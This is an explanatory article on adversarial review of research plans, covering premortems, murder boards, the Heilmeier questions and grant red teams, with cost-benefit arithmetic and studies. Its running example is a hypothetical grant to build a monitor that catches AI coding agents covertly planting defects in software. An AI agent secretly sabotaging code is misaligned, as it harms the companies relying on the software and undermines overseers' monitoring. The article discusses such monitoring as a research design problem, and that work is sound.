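# Structured adversarial review of research plans before resources are committed

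## How premortems, murder boards, Heilmeier questions and grant red teams work

In structured adversarial review, an organisation assigns people to find reasons why a plan will fail, before it commits money, staff or computing time. Armed forces, space agencies, companies and charitable funders use some form of it. In a premortem, a team assumes that its own plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. A murder board is a panel that aggressively questions the people who wrote a plan before it goes forward for approval. The Heilmeier questions are a list that anyone proposing a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, must answer. A red team attacks a plan or analysis that its members did not write, and a grant red team does this to a funder's case for making a grant.

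An adversarial review assigns someone to look for the one flaw that would make a research plan fail. In ordinary peer review, reviewers usually score a proposal for quality and rank it against others, and no one in particular is given that task.

### A plan with a hidden flaw

In an imaginary AI safety plan, a team of six asks a funder for $1.5 million and eighteen months to build a sabotage detector for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run software with little supervision. The team will run one company's agent on 10,000 programming jobs, on the company's own servers, and keep a full record of each job. The researchers will order the agent to slip a hidden defect into the software in half of the jobs and will give no such order in the rest. They will then train a second AI model, the detector, to tell the two halves apart, and test it on 2,000 records not used in training.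 The project succeeds if the detector flags at least 95% of the sabotaged jobs and no more than 1% of the honest ones. The stated aim is to give companies a tool for catching sabotage that nobody ordered.

The sabotaged half of the records comes from agents that were ordered to plant a defect. Such an agent will often mention the order in its working notes, set out a plan for following it, and plant the kind of defect it described. The detector can reach 95% by learning to spot those traces. An agent that plants a defect unprompted may leave none of them, so the detector might well miss it. The 2,000 test records cannot reveal this problem because they come from the same set of orders as the training records. The team could meet every target on time and still deliver a tool that fails to catch unprompted sabotage, the one job companies want it for.

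This is a fatal flaw, meaning a defect that, if left in place, stops a project from achieving its stated aim however well the rest is done. Such a flaw can still be repairable. The team could, for instance, train some agents to plant defects without any order appearing in the record, and test the detector on those. The repair takes a few weeks of redesign if someone points out the flaw before the work starts, but costs most of the grant eighteen months later.

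The plan also has two lesser weaknesses. The company's security office needs four months to release records from its servers, which one engineer on the team knows from an earlier job but has not mentioned. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also leave people with many false alarms to check. If a company runs 20,000 agent jobs a day and one job in 100,000 involves real sabotage, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms every five days, compared with about one real case. A stricter threshold or a second, slower check might fix that.

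These problems cover most of what a reviewer has to look for. A flaw of concept means that the central idea is false. For example, if sabotage left no trace in an agent's records, no detector of this type could work. A flaw of method means that the study cannot answer its own question, even if the idea is sound. The orders to the agent are a flaw of this kind. A flaw of feasibility means that the team cannot do the work with the time, people and equipment it has, and the wait for the security office could become one. A flaw of relevance means that the team does everything it promised but the result is of no use to the people it was for, as could happen if no company can cope with the false alarms.

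A reviewer can go wrong by passing a bad plan or rejecting a good one. The hit rate is the share of truly flawed plans, or of known flaws, that a review detects. A false stop is a sound plan rejected because a review wrongly judged it flawed. Suppose 20 of 100 plans have a fatal flaw, and a review rejects 15 plans, including 12 of the flawed ones. Its hit rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and it has made three false stops. Rejecting all 100 plans would raise the hit rate to 100% but produce 80 false stops, so a hit rate means little on its own.

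False stops, in which reviewers reject a good plan, are hard to count because a rejected plan usually produces no results. In ASK Magazine's *From Masters with Masters* (2013), Jack Boyd, who had worked at NASA's Ames Research Center for more than sixty years, recalled that the engineer R. T. Jones could not at first publish his paper on the swept-back wing, a design now used across aviation. Boyd said the people who decided thought the idea was dumb because birds do not have swept-back wings. This is one man's memory, and it concerns a finished paper rather than a plan, but it shows how a reviewer can reject good work for a reason that sounds like common sense.

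### The premortem

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that projects fail partly because people who know the work and worry about its weaknesses are reluctant to say so during planning, when it would help most. Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, designed the premortem to make it safe for them to speak up.

In a premortem, the leader first briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for American weather forecasters, contains an earlier version of the exercise from 2003. In that version, the leader jokingly describes a crystal ball that shows a disaster so complete that the team members are no longer speaking to each other, but the ball was too cheap to show the cause. Everyone then writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. The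 handout allows three minutes. Next, each person reads out one reason from their list. Klein has the project manager go first, and the round continues until every reason is recorded. Afterwards, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In the forecasters' version, the team addresses the two or three most worrying items immediately, schedules another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months to check whether any of the problems have started. The exercise itself takes about an hour.

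In a premortem, people write before anyone speaks, so the first speaker cannot set the direction for the rest. Everyone has to read something out, so an objection is an answer to the leader's request, and nobody needs to volunteer as the one who doubts. The most unusual part is that the leader declares that the plan has failed and asks what did go wrong, instead of asking what might go wrong as in a normal critique. According to the handout, people who worry about a plan still assume, without noticing, that it will work, and this narrows what they look for. Klein cites a 1989 experiment for the claim that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

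In one session described in the 2007 article, an executive at a very large company wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency's policy change, which had weakened the business case. In another session the article describes, on a research project, a senior executive pointed out that the team would not have time to prepare its business case before the next corporate review of new products. Nobody had mentioned a time limit in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

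The best example is a premortem on software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field, when users needed quick results. He argued that the project was impractical unless someone found a way around this. Nobody else in the room had seen this fatal flaw. The premortem also brought out a solution, because the algorithm's developers had already built a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

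The method's inventor picked all of these success stories, but they are consistent with an account from the consulting firm McKinsey. *Premortems* describes a session at a technology company that was about to build a data-analysis system for an aviation programme. The project leader asked everyone to imagine that the project had flopped six months later, gave them two minutes to write, and went round the room three times. The biggest problems they raised were organisational and cultural: getting resources and senior signatures in time, and winning over people who did not want to learn a new system. This is roughly what one would expect, because a premortem collects what the team already knows but has kept quiet about, and much of that concerns bosses, budgets, deadlines and other departments.

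Premortems differ in who runs them. At the technology company, the project leader ran the session and read out the first reason for failure to show that candour was safe. Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, argues in the McKinsey podcast *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track* that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run a premortem. He thinks the best choice is somebody with no stake in the outcome and enough standing to manage the discussion. His sessions also last much longer, between half a day and a day.

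According to Lovallo, a premortem usually takes place after the organisation has decided to go ahead, and its purpose is to reduce the project's risks, not to reopen the decision. This changes people's incentives, because a team member who names a problem is helping the project and does not put colleagues' jobs or a favourite idea in danger. But it also means that teams using premortems repair plans far more often than they reject them. The air-campaign team was lucky that a shortcut existed, because the procedure has no step at which anyone would have cancelled the project without one.

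Suppose the detector team holds a premortem. The engineer who knows about the security office can now easily raise the problem, and writes that the records arrived four months late. Someone else writes that the company changed its agent halfway through, or that the lead researcher took another job. These answers are useful, but the flaw in the sabotaged records would probably not come up, because all six members helped to design the study or at least accepted the design, and none of them has an unspoken doubt about it. Also, when people hear that the project has failed, they picture a failure they would notice, such as a detector that scores 70%, whereas the fatal flaw in this plan would produce a detector that scores 95% and appears to work.

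A careful leader could improve the odds by declaring a different failure: the detector met all its targets and three companies installed it, but last week an agent sabotaged one of those companies without setting off an alarm. The team now has to explain how a detector can score well and still be useless, and somebody may well think of the orders.

### The murder board

A murder board brings in experts from outside the team and lets them be rude. Bellotti's *Kill It with Fire*, a book on replacing old computer systems, describes a panel that questions a plan in front of the people who proposed it. The panel challenges the plan's assumptions and looks for flaws, but also tries "to outright murder the ideas". In technical fields where mistakes are very expensive, such as satellite operation, the panel includes specialists in the system and in every system it connects to, and members must voice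 even slight suspicions. There is no standard procedure beyond this. The team presents its plan, the panel interrupts, and the session continues until the panel has no more objections or the team can't answer them.

The origin of the murder board is uncertain, though most accounts credit the Pentagon. Another account credits Hans Mark, a nuclear physicist who directed the Ames Research Center from 1969 to 1977, but the evidence for it is thin. NASA's *Atmosphere of Freedom* (2014), a history of the centre, credits him only with the board at Ames. It also notes that he brought many management techniques he had seen used in the nuclear field, where he had led the experimental physics division at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The murder board may well have been one of them, though the history does not trace it further back. The phrase itself predates both. Transblawg's *Up before the murder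 board* (2005), a post on a language blog, reports the columnist William Safire's finding that a Massachusetts newspaper printed "Murder Board" in 1916 as a translation of the German term for a police homicide squad. The blogger doubts that the modern sense comes from there.

The murder board also has a different job in each of the two origin stories. In the Pentagon's version, described in a Guardian report that Transblawg quotes, experienced officers examine every important mission and cancel any that is poorly planned. The Ames board prepared staff for a decision made elsewhere. When Mark arrived, Ames was rumoured to be closing, and he wanted his staff to hold research areas that they could defend against any attack. The board was a standing group of critics who questioned anyone with a new project, in order, as NASA puts it, "to toughen them up" for their presentations at headquarters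 in Washington, which made the real decision.

In politics, "murder board" nearly always means a rehearsal. *Murder board*, from A Way with Words, quotes a 2005 newspaper report on the board that helped Judge John Roberts prepare for his confirmation as chief justice. The entry for *murder* in Green's Dictionary of Slang gives both senses of the term, a selection panel and a panel that grills a candidate as practice.

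The distinction matters for finding fatal flaws because a gate removes flawed plans, while a rehearsal might remove the flaw or only teach people how to answer questions about it. Ed Hoffman, later NASA's chief knowledge officer, told a story in ASK Magazine that shows the danger, though it didn't involve a formal board. In 1983, as a psychology student at a party Mark held for aerospace interns, he had to explain in front of everyone what he was doing there. He said he studied how leaders perform. Mark asked for help in becoming a better leader, and Hoffman kept turning the questions back on him. Half an hour later, Mark said he still wasn't sure why Hoffman was there but had liked the answer. Aggressive questioning rewards people who stay calm and talk well, even when their plans are bad.

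Whether the panel finds the fatal flaw in the detector plan depends largely on its members. Someone who has trained detectors before would very likely ask, within minutes, what else differs between the two halves of the records apart from the sabotage, and the team would have no good answer. Without such a person, the panel might ask how the team knows that the detector works, hear about the 2,000 unseen records, and move on because that sounds like the right precaution.

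A murder board would probably miss the four-month wait at the security office. Only the engineer knows about it, the panel has no reason to ask, and few people volunteer a weakness while their plan is under attack. A premortem is better at exposing this kind of problem. A panelist from a company that runs coding agents might raise the false alarms, which is a reason to invite future users as well as technical experts.

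According to Bellotti, a murder board is useful only before an extremely stressful event, such as a hearing in front of a hostile committee. A day of hostile questions is out of proportion for a small grant. Tim Koller, a McKinsey partner who appeared with Lovallo, suggests matching the technique to the sum at stake. When the sum is small, he told McKinsey, he would appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the proposal whatever their private opinion and asks tough questions without building a full case.

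### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, an engineer whose early work helped create the liquid crystal display, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He left the agency a list of questions, known as the Heilmeier catechism, which it still asks about every proposed research programme. He later used the list as an executive at Texas Instruments and then at Bellcore, the research company of the regional telephone firms, and other organisations have since copied it. At DARPA, his use of the questions led to a dispute with the AI researchers the agency was funding.

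Sources differ on the number of Heilmeier questions. IndustryWeek's *1993 Tech Leader* (1993) counted nine, as does the list in the National Academy of Engineering's memorial tribute, *George H. Heilmeier* (2017). The current version, in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, has eight, mainly because DARPA has joined "Who cares?" to the question that follows it. A slightly more substantive difference is that the tribute's version of the fifth question covers "the risks and the payoffs", while DARPA's covers only the risks.

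DARPA lists the questions without explaining what each is for, but the wording makes most of the purposes clear. The list below uses DARPA's version and adds the purpose each question seems to have and the answer the detector team might give.

1. "What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon." Technical language can hide a vague aim, even from the person using it. The team writes that it wants to catch AI agents that secretly damage the software they are working on.
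2. "How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice?" A team that does not know its field will struggle here, and so will one whose problem somebody has already solved. The detector team explains that companies rely on automated tests and human reviewers, who cannot read everything.
3. "What is new in your approach", and why do you expect it to work? The first part is there to expose repetition of old work. The second is where a flaw of concept or method ought to surface, as the team has to give a reason. Its reason is that similar detectors have scored well on similar records. That is true, and those detectors may have had the same flaw.
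4. "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" This is the test of relevance. The false alarms should come up here, provided that someone has asked a company how many alarms a day it could check.
5. "What are the risks?" The answer shows how hard the team has looked for its own weak points. It cannot contain a risk that the team has not thought of. The detector team names staff turnover and the price of computing.
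6. "How much will it cost?" An implausible budget is often the first sign that nobody has worked through the tasks. This team's $1.5 million looks reasonable.
7. "How long will it take?" The answer should expose hidden delays. If the schedule needs a line for the release of the records, the engineer may finally speak up about the security office.
8. "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" The team has to commit itself in advance to a test that it could fail, and the mid-term exam gives the agency an occasion to stop paying. The detector team offers its 95% and its 1%.

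The team's written answers now contain the fatal flaw, but it is split between two of them. In the first answer, the team promises to catch agents that do damage in secret. In the eighth, it proposes to test the detector on agents acting under orders. An official who compared the two answers could see the gap, but most people read a form in order, and an official who did so would probably see a clear aim and an unusually strict test. The Heilmeier questions are a good template for a proposal, but they don't require anyone to compare the answers, so they serve as an adversarial review only if the reader's job is to find a reason to say no.

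The Heilmeier questions take little of the reviewers' time, because the team does most of the work and a plan that fails the first question never reaches a panel. The eighth question also sets up a second decision after the project has started, which a premortem or a murder board normally does not. Lovallo told McKinsey about a similar device. Before a company builds a plant, the project's champion states how many units a day it should be producing, and at what cost, by the time spending reaches $100 million. If output is a quarter of that at three times the cost, the company changes course or gives up, and the earlier promise makes it harder to argue for just a little more money. He would limit such commitments to the three to five assumptions that matter most. For the detector, the obvious one is that sabotage done under orders resembles sabotage done without them. A mid-term exam in month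 four, on a few dozen cases without orders, would expose the flaw even if every reviewer had missed it at the start, and most of the money would still be unspent.

### The grant red team

A red team has more time than a murder board. Red teams are common in military planning. In a 2016 note, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised commanders to have independent experts critique operations during planning. In a company, McKinsey's Koller would reserve red teams for big decisions, such as a major acquisition, and set them against a "blue team" that argues in favour. Lovallo adds that members should either believe in the side they argue or not care about the outcome, because people are less persuasive when they argue against their own convictions.

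The fullest public account of a red team in grant-making is GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024). GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities and recommends where donors should give. Between August and November 2023, it looked for mistakes in its own research on its four top charities, which work on malaria, vitamin A deficiency and childhood vaccination. These charities had received over a billion dollars because of its recommendations.

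About five research staff worked full time on each charity for two weeks. Most had little experience of the programme, which GiveWell considered an advantage because they had no earlier conclusions to protect. Another five to seven colleagues who knew the area better answered their questions and judged their arguments. Meanwhile, GiveWell sent its reports to one to four outside experts per programme, who replied in writing and, where possible, met the team. The core team alone must have put in around 40 person-weeks.

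The instructions were broad. Staff had to say how GiveWell could be overestimating or underestimating a charity's effect, which issues most deserved a closer look, and whether GiveWell would approach the programme the same way if it were new to it. That last question is a clever one for an organisation with years of work behind a grant, because it prompts people to ignore what the organisation has already spent. The outside experts had to say which parts of the case were unclear and which assumptions seemed off.

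The red team had no veto. It produced what GiveWell calls "a prioritized to-do list", and the grants continued while staff investigated the items one by one. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that this follow-up later shifted tens of millions of dollars in grants. Unlike a review before a first commitment, the red teaming took place after GiveWell had funded these programmes for years, so it could influence only the next round of funding.

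The red team did not find everything in its two weeks of full-time work. Afterward, a critic told GiveWell that a pooled analysis of many trials, a key piece of its evidence on vitamin A, showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. The red team had not flagged this. GiveWell also regretted having so little back-and-forth with the outside experts, and it found that parts of its own analysis were too hard to follow for anyone to critique them properly.

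The detector plan would suit this treatment. If three people had two weeks with the plan and a hundred trial records, one of them would presumably open the sabotaged ones and notice how often the agent's notes refer to the order. They could then write a crude program that only searches the records for the wording of the orders. If this program sorted the two halves almost as well as the detector is supposed to, the detector's success would not show that it recognises sabotage in general, because a word search can't do that. A murder board could only have raised the suspicion, and the team could have argued it away.

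A red team of this kind would still have blind spots. The wait at the security office is in nobody's documents, so the attackers would learn of it only if they interviewed the engineer. Whether they considered false alarms would depend on their instructions, and a team told to check the method may never ask who will use the tool. Red teaming is also limited by cost. GiveWell says in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) that it lacks the capacity to red-team every grant this thoroughly. Six person-weeks of skilled work may be good value for a $1.5 million project, but could cost about as much as the grant for a $50,000 one.

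### The four practices side by side

The table gives the usual form of each practice. Organisations adapt all four, and the last column varies most.

| Practice | Who attacks | What they may see | When | For how long | Can they stop the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The plan's own team, preferably with a neutral person in charge | The plan, and whatever the members know about their own organisation | Usually after the decision to proceed | About an hour in the National Weather Service handout; half a day to a day according to McKinsey | No. The project manager revises the plan |
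| Murder board | A panel of experts from outside the team | The proposal, and the authors' answers on the spot | Before the plan goes up for approval | Usually one sitting, with no standard length | Yes on a board that acts as a gate, as at the Pentagon. The Ames board prepared people for a decision elsewhere |
| Heilmeier questions | The official who reads the answers, if that person is looking for reasons to refuse | What the team has written | Before approval, and again at the mid-term and final "exams" | No set time | Yes, if the reader controls the money |
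| Grant red team | Staff who did not write the case for the grant, with outside experts | The funder's full analysis and data, and the colleagues who know them | Before the next grant; at GiveWell, after years of earlier funding | Two weeks full time per charity at GiveWell | Not at GiveWell, where the findings became a list of issues to investigate |

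## When a review is worth its cost, and why it misses flaws

A premortem costs a funder almost nothing, while a red team like GiveWell's takes weeks of skilled work. A funder also has to weigh the money it saves by dropping a doomed project against the value it loses by dropping a sound one, and both are often larger than the cost of the review.

### The value of reviewing one plan

Suppose that a funder would pay for every plan if it held no review, and that it drops every plan a review flags. The value of the review then depends on six quantities:

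- p, the share of plans with a fatal flaw
- s, the hit rate
- C, the spending saved when the funder drops a flawed plan
- f, the false-stop rate, meaning the share of sound plans that the review wrongly stops
- V, the net value of a sound project, over and above what it costs
- r, the cost of reviewing one plan

With probability p·s, a plan is flawed and the review catches it, which saves C. With probability (1 − p)·f, the plan is sound and the review stops it anyway, which loses V. The funder pays r in every case, so:

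net value = p·s·C − (1 − p)·f·V − r

Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth doing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces it back to Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

Suppose 30% of plans are flawed, and a £5,000 review stops 40% of the flawed plans but also 10% of the sound ones. A flawed project wastes £500,000, and a sound one has a net value of £400,000. The review saves 0.3 × 0.4 × £500,000 = £60,000 per plan and loses 0.7 × 0.1 × £400,000 = £28,000 by stopping sound plans. After the £5,000 fee, the funder gains £27,000 per plan.

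If a sound project is worth £2 million instead, false stops cost £140,000 per plan, and the gain of £27,000 becomes a loss of £85,000, even though the reviewers are just as good. The review breaks even when a sound project is worth about £786,000. All these figures are invented, including the hit rate, but researchers have measured real hit rates by planting errors for reviewers to find.

V is probably the hardest of the six to estimate, because it should reflect the value of the sound plans that reviewers wrongly stop, and these may not be typical sound plans. If reviewers mostly stop strange-looking ideas, such as R. T. Jones's swept-back wing, the average value of a sound plan could be much too low an estimate.

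In the first example, the review flags 19 of every 100 plans. Twelve of those (about 63%) have a fatal flaw, so more than a third of the rejected teams had a sound plan. Of the 81 plans that pass, 18 (about 22%) still have a fatal flaw, compared with 30% of plans before the review, so passing is only weak evidence that a plan is sound.

The formula also assumes that, without a review, the funder should fund every plan. That is true here because an unreviewed plan is worth £130,000 on average. If half of the plans were flawed, the average would be a loss of £50,000, and a funder without a review should fund nothing. The review would then add value by finding plans worth funding, at a gain of £25,000 per plan. Böttcher and Felder give the general thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer derived for medical tests in 1980. With the first set of figures, the review is worth holding if between about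 19% and 54% of plans are flawed. Below that range the funder should fund plans unreviewed, and above it even the plans that pass lose money on average. When V is £2 million, the lower limit rises to 51%.

Assuming that every flagged plan is dropped is a simplification, because teams can repair some flaws, as the detector team could. Suppose a repair costs k. Catching a flawed plan is now worth C + V − k, since the funder avoids a wasted project and gets a working one instead. Flagging a sound plan costs only k, for a needless redesign. The net value becomes p·s·(C + V − k) − (1 − p)·f·k − r. With k at £50,000 and V at £2 million, the loss of £85,000 becomes a gain of £285,500. That is the best case, as it assumes that every flaw is repairable, but it explains why a premortem can raise many false alarms and still be worthwhile, unlike a murder board with the power to cancel valuable projects.

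### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the funder hires a second reviewer, equally good and expensive, and lets either reviewer stop a plan. If their errors are independent, a flawed plan gets through only when both miss the flaw, so the hit rate rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. The false-stop rate also rises, from 10% to 19%. The gain is £32,800 per plan, only £5,800 more than with one reviewer.

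The funder could instead let either reviewer fund a plan. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares these two arrangements, which it calls a hierarchy and a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at both levels, so either reviewer can stop it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, and either can fund it. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

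| Reviewers and rule | Hit rate | False-stop rate | Net value per plan if V is £400,000 | Net value per plan if V is £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 10% | £27,000 | −£85,000 |
| Two with independent errors, either can stop | 64% | 19% | £32,800 | −£180,000 |
| Two with independent errors, either can fund | 16% | 1% | £11,200 | £0 |
| Two who always agree, under either rule | 40% | 10% | £22,000 | −£90,000 |

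*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a shorter paper by Sah and Stiglitz, offers a simple way to choose between the rules. Both rules fund a plan that both reviewers like and drop one that both dislike, so only split decisions matter. In the example, reviewers split on about 27 of 100 plans, roughly 13 sound and 14 flawed. If a sound project is worth £400,000, these 27 plans lose money on average, so the funder should let either reviewer stop them. Above about £571,000, for instance at £2 million, the funder should pay for all of them.

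With fixed error rates, a worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy. But reviewers may judge differently once they know how their decisions will be combined. In a 1985 draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how strict to be. Reviewers in a polyarchy became stricter, because nobody would recheck their approvals and some of the projects they saw had already been rejected by another reviewer. In an example where good projects gained as much as bad ones lost, the polyarchy did better than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the projects were good, the reverse of the result with fixed error rates. If a funder gives every reviewer a veto, each may therefore rely on the others to reject bad projects.

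All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, and shared errors remove most of the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer has the same training as the first and, in half of all cases, reaches the same verdict for the same reason. If either reviewer can stop a plan, the hit rate is 52%, the false-stop rate is 14.5% and the gain is £27,400, which is £400 more than with one reviewer.

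Large panels have the same problem when their members share biases. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that k reviewers whose biases have a correlation of ρ remove bias only as well as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reviewers. Twelve reviewers trained so alike that ρ is 0.9 therefore remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's verdicts are more consistent than one member's but almost as biased. Random variation in reviewing is large. Arbuzov cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A bigger panel would reduce such disagreement, but the experiments cannot show how many flaws both committees missed.

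Shared errors are easier to measure in AI models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject about 1,550 items with known answers, including programs and mathematical solutions with planted errors. When they reran the same model, it made nearly identical errors, with a median correlation of 1.00. Errors from open-weight models of different families had a correlation of about 0.6. By their formula, a majority vote of infinitely many such models, each right 80% of the time, would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with zero if the errors were independent.

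In these models, a review is a vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, justify this by arguing that people cannot share everything they know, so each member passes on only a yes or a no. Adversarial reviewers can do somewhat better because they give reasons. If one panelist points out the problem with the detector's training records, the others can check the point and agree, and the team can answer a mistaken objection before the panel rejects the plan because of it. One good objection might then be enough, provided a reviewer thinks of it and says it.

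### Why reviewers miss flaws

Sometimes no reviewer has the necessary knowledge, as with the detector plan's wait at the security office. Adding ten more machine-learning experts to the panel would raise the cost but barely change the hit rate.

In other cases the reviewers have the knowledge but share the authors' assumptions. People can do this without colluding, as Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested a method for making software safer, which runs several independently written programs and takes a majority vote, in the hope that the programs will not all fail at once. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, with instructions not to discuss the work. In a million tests, six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet joint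 failures were far more common than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Reviewers of a research plan have usually learned the same methods as its authors, so they probably miss the same flaws. That would explain why a panel of experts might be satisfied with the detector team's unseen test records.

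Fear of speaking differs from the other causes because somebody has already noticed the flaw, which probably makes it the easiest cause to fix. Klein designed the premortem to address this fear. If everyone in the room answers to the same director, a second and a third colleague may well keep quiet for the same reason as the first.

Finally, some flaws appear only when the work begins. Clinical trials are the best-documented case, because British researchers often run a feasibility study, a small study to find out whether a full trial could work. On a trial registry, Morgan, Hejdenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Are some feasibility studies more feasible than others?*, found 27 such studies that reported that the full trial was not feasible. Difficulty in recruiting or keeping patients was a reason in 18 of them. A reviewer can ask whether enough patients will agree to take part, but no one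 can know until someone asks the patients.

### A review or a small pilot

A pilot can find flaws of this kind, but it costs much more than a review. Morgan, Hejdenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do feasibility studies contribute to, or avoid, waste in research?*, surveyed the leaders of 89 feasibility studies funded by one programme of the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a British public body. The leaders judged a full trial feasible in 57 cases and not feasible in 20, and were unsure in 12. The average feasibility study cost about £219,000, compared with £1.16 million for a full trial.

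The 89 studies cost £19.5 million in total, and the 2018 survey estimates that the 20 negative results saved up to about £20 million. Financially, the programme roughly broke even. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that all 20 trials would have won funding and then failed. Only 15 of the 36 teams that found a trial feasible and applied for more money had received any. But the estimate leaves out savings from the 12 uncertain cases and any improvements to the trials that went ahead. The delay may matter more than the money, because a feasibility study adds about three years to a process that already takes about five.

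These pilots cost roughly 19% of a full trial. At the same ratio, a pilot for the £500,000 project in the first example would cost £94,000. If it catches 90% of flawed plans and wrongly stops 2% of sound ones, and V is £400,000, the pilot gains £35,400 per plan, compared with £27,000 from the review. But if the delay reduces the value of each sound project by a tenth, the pilot's gain drops to about £8,000.

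Even if it causes no delay, such a pilot pays for itself only if more than about 22% of plans are flawed, which is roughly the share of flawed plans among those that pass the £5,000 review. A funder who has already reviewed its plans would therefore gain nothing by piloting all those that passed, and would do better to pilot the few about which reviewers had a specific doubt that they could not settle by argument. The 2021 study of the trial registry also supports piloting selectively. Of the 160 feasibility studies with a known outcome, 133 found the full trial feasible, which suggests either that many of them were unnecessary or that teams often leave bad news unpublished.

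A pilot also has to test for the right thing. If the detector team ran a small version of its study, with 500 jobs and the same orders to the agent, the detector would do well and everyone would feel reassured. The team would include jobs without orders only if somebody already suspected the flaw.

Then someone has to act on a bad result. *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* gives a clear stopping rule for a trial of steroids for sudden hearing loss. The trial should have recruited 81 patients after nine months. Its status is red if it has recruited fewer than 70% of that number or if more than 10% of patients have dropped out. But a red status leads only to a discussion with the funder and the trial's steering committee about whether to continue.

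Such discussions rarely stop a trial. Rosala-Hallas, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *A review of current practice in the design and assessment*, examined 57 NIHR trials with an internal pilot, which is an early phase of the trial itself. Fifty-six went on to the full trial, including 14 that had missed their own targets, and the other was on hold. This is partly reasonable, because funders tend to choose internal pilots for trials they already expect to work. Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, also note that a missed target can have a temporary cause, such as a trial manager's illness.

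If nobody will ever stop a project, the C in the formula is never saved, and a pilot is worth its cost only if it leads to a better design. Of the 57 trials, 14 did change their design after the pilot, mostly in how they recruited patients. Funders can be stricter. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, terminates some projects partway through. A funder that wants to save money this way should decide before the pilot starts who has the authority to end the project and which excuses for poor results that person will accept.

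## Experiments on premortems

A premortem takes as little as an hour, so it would be worth running even if it rarely caught a fatal flaw. Few researchers have tested whether it catches more fatal flaws than an ordinary discussion. In a business-school project, *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) described five studies as the bulk of the research since Klein's 2007 article, although a Google search at the time returned 278,000 results.

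The researchers also measured different outcomes. A premortem might make people less confident in a plan, help them think of more or better reasons it could fail, or lead them to find and fix a fatal flaw, which is the result a funder wants. Most experimenters have measured confidence or the number of reasons, which are the easiest to score.

### The 30% figure

The 30% figure that Klein cites comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, explains that they varied how certain an event was. Some people imagined that it had definitely happened, and others considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the experiment does not support Klein's description of the figure as a gain in people's ability to "correctly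 identify" reasons.

Their own, milder conclusion, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, was that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making". A later management textbook from Saylor Academy departs further from the experiment by crediting the 30% to "imagining what could go wrong", which is closer to what the group that gave fewer reasons did.

Suppose someone lists ten reasons a plan might fail in an ordinary discussion and thirteen in a premortem, and each reason has a 2% chance of naming the plan's fatal flaw. The chance that the flaw is on the list rises from about 18% to 23%, an improvement of roughly a quarter, so Klein's version would be nearly right. But this assumes that the last three reasons are as good as the first ten. They could be worse if people write down the most serious problems first, or better if the first ten are problems everyone already knows about.

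Later experiments at Michigan Technological University tested the premortem against a stronger alternative than earlier ones had, an exercise in which people imagine the worst case. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and of solutions. In the other, 82 people worked alone or in groups on a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. Teams normally run premortems on plans they know well, so this advantage may not carry over to normal use, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. In both experiments, the two methods turned up different kinds of problem, which is a reason to try both on an important plan.

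### Lower confidence

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports the first controlled test of a premortem's effect on confidence. Klein invented the technique. The researchers asked 178 students, in five groups of about 36, to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem, one critiqued the plan, one listed its pros and cons, one listed only its cons, and a control group used none of these methods. All the students rated their confidence in the plan several times during the experiment.

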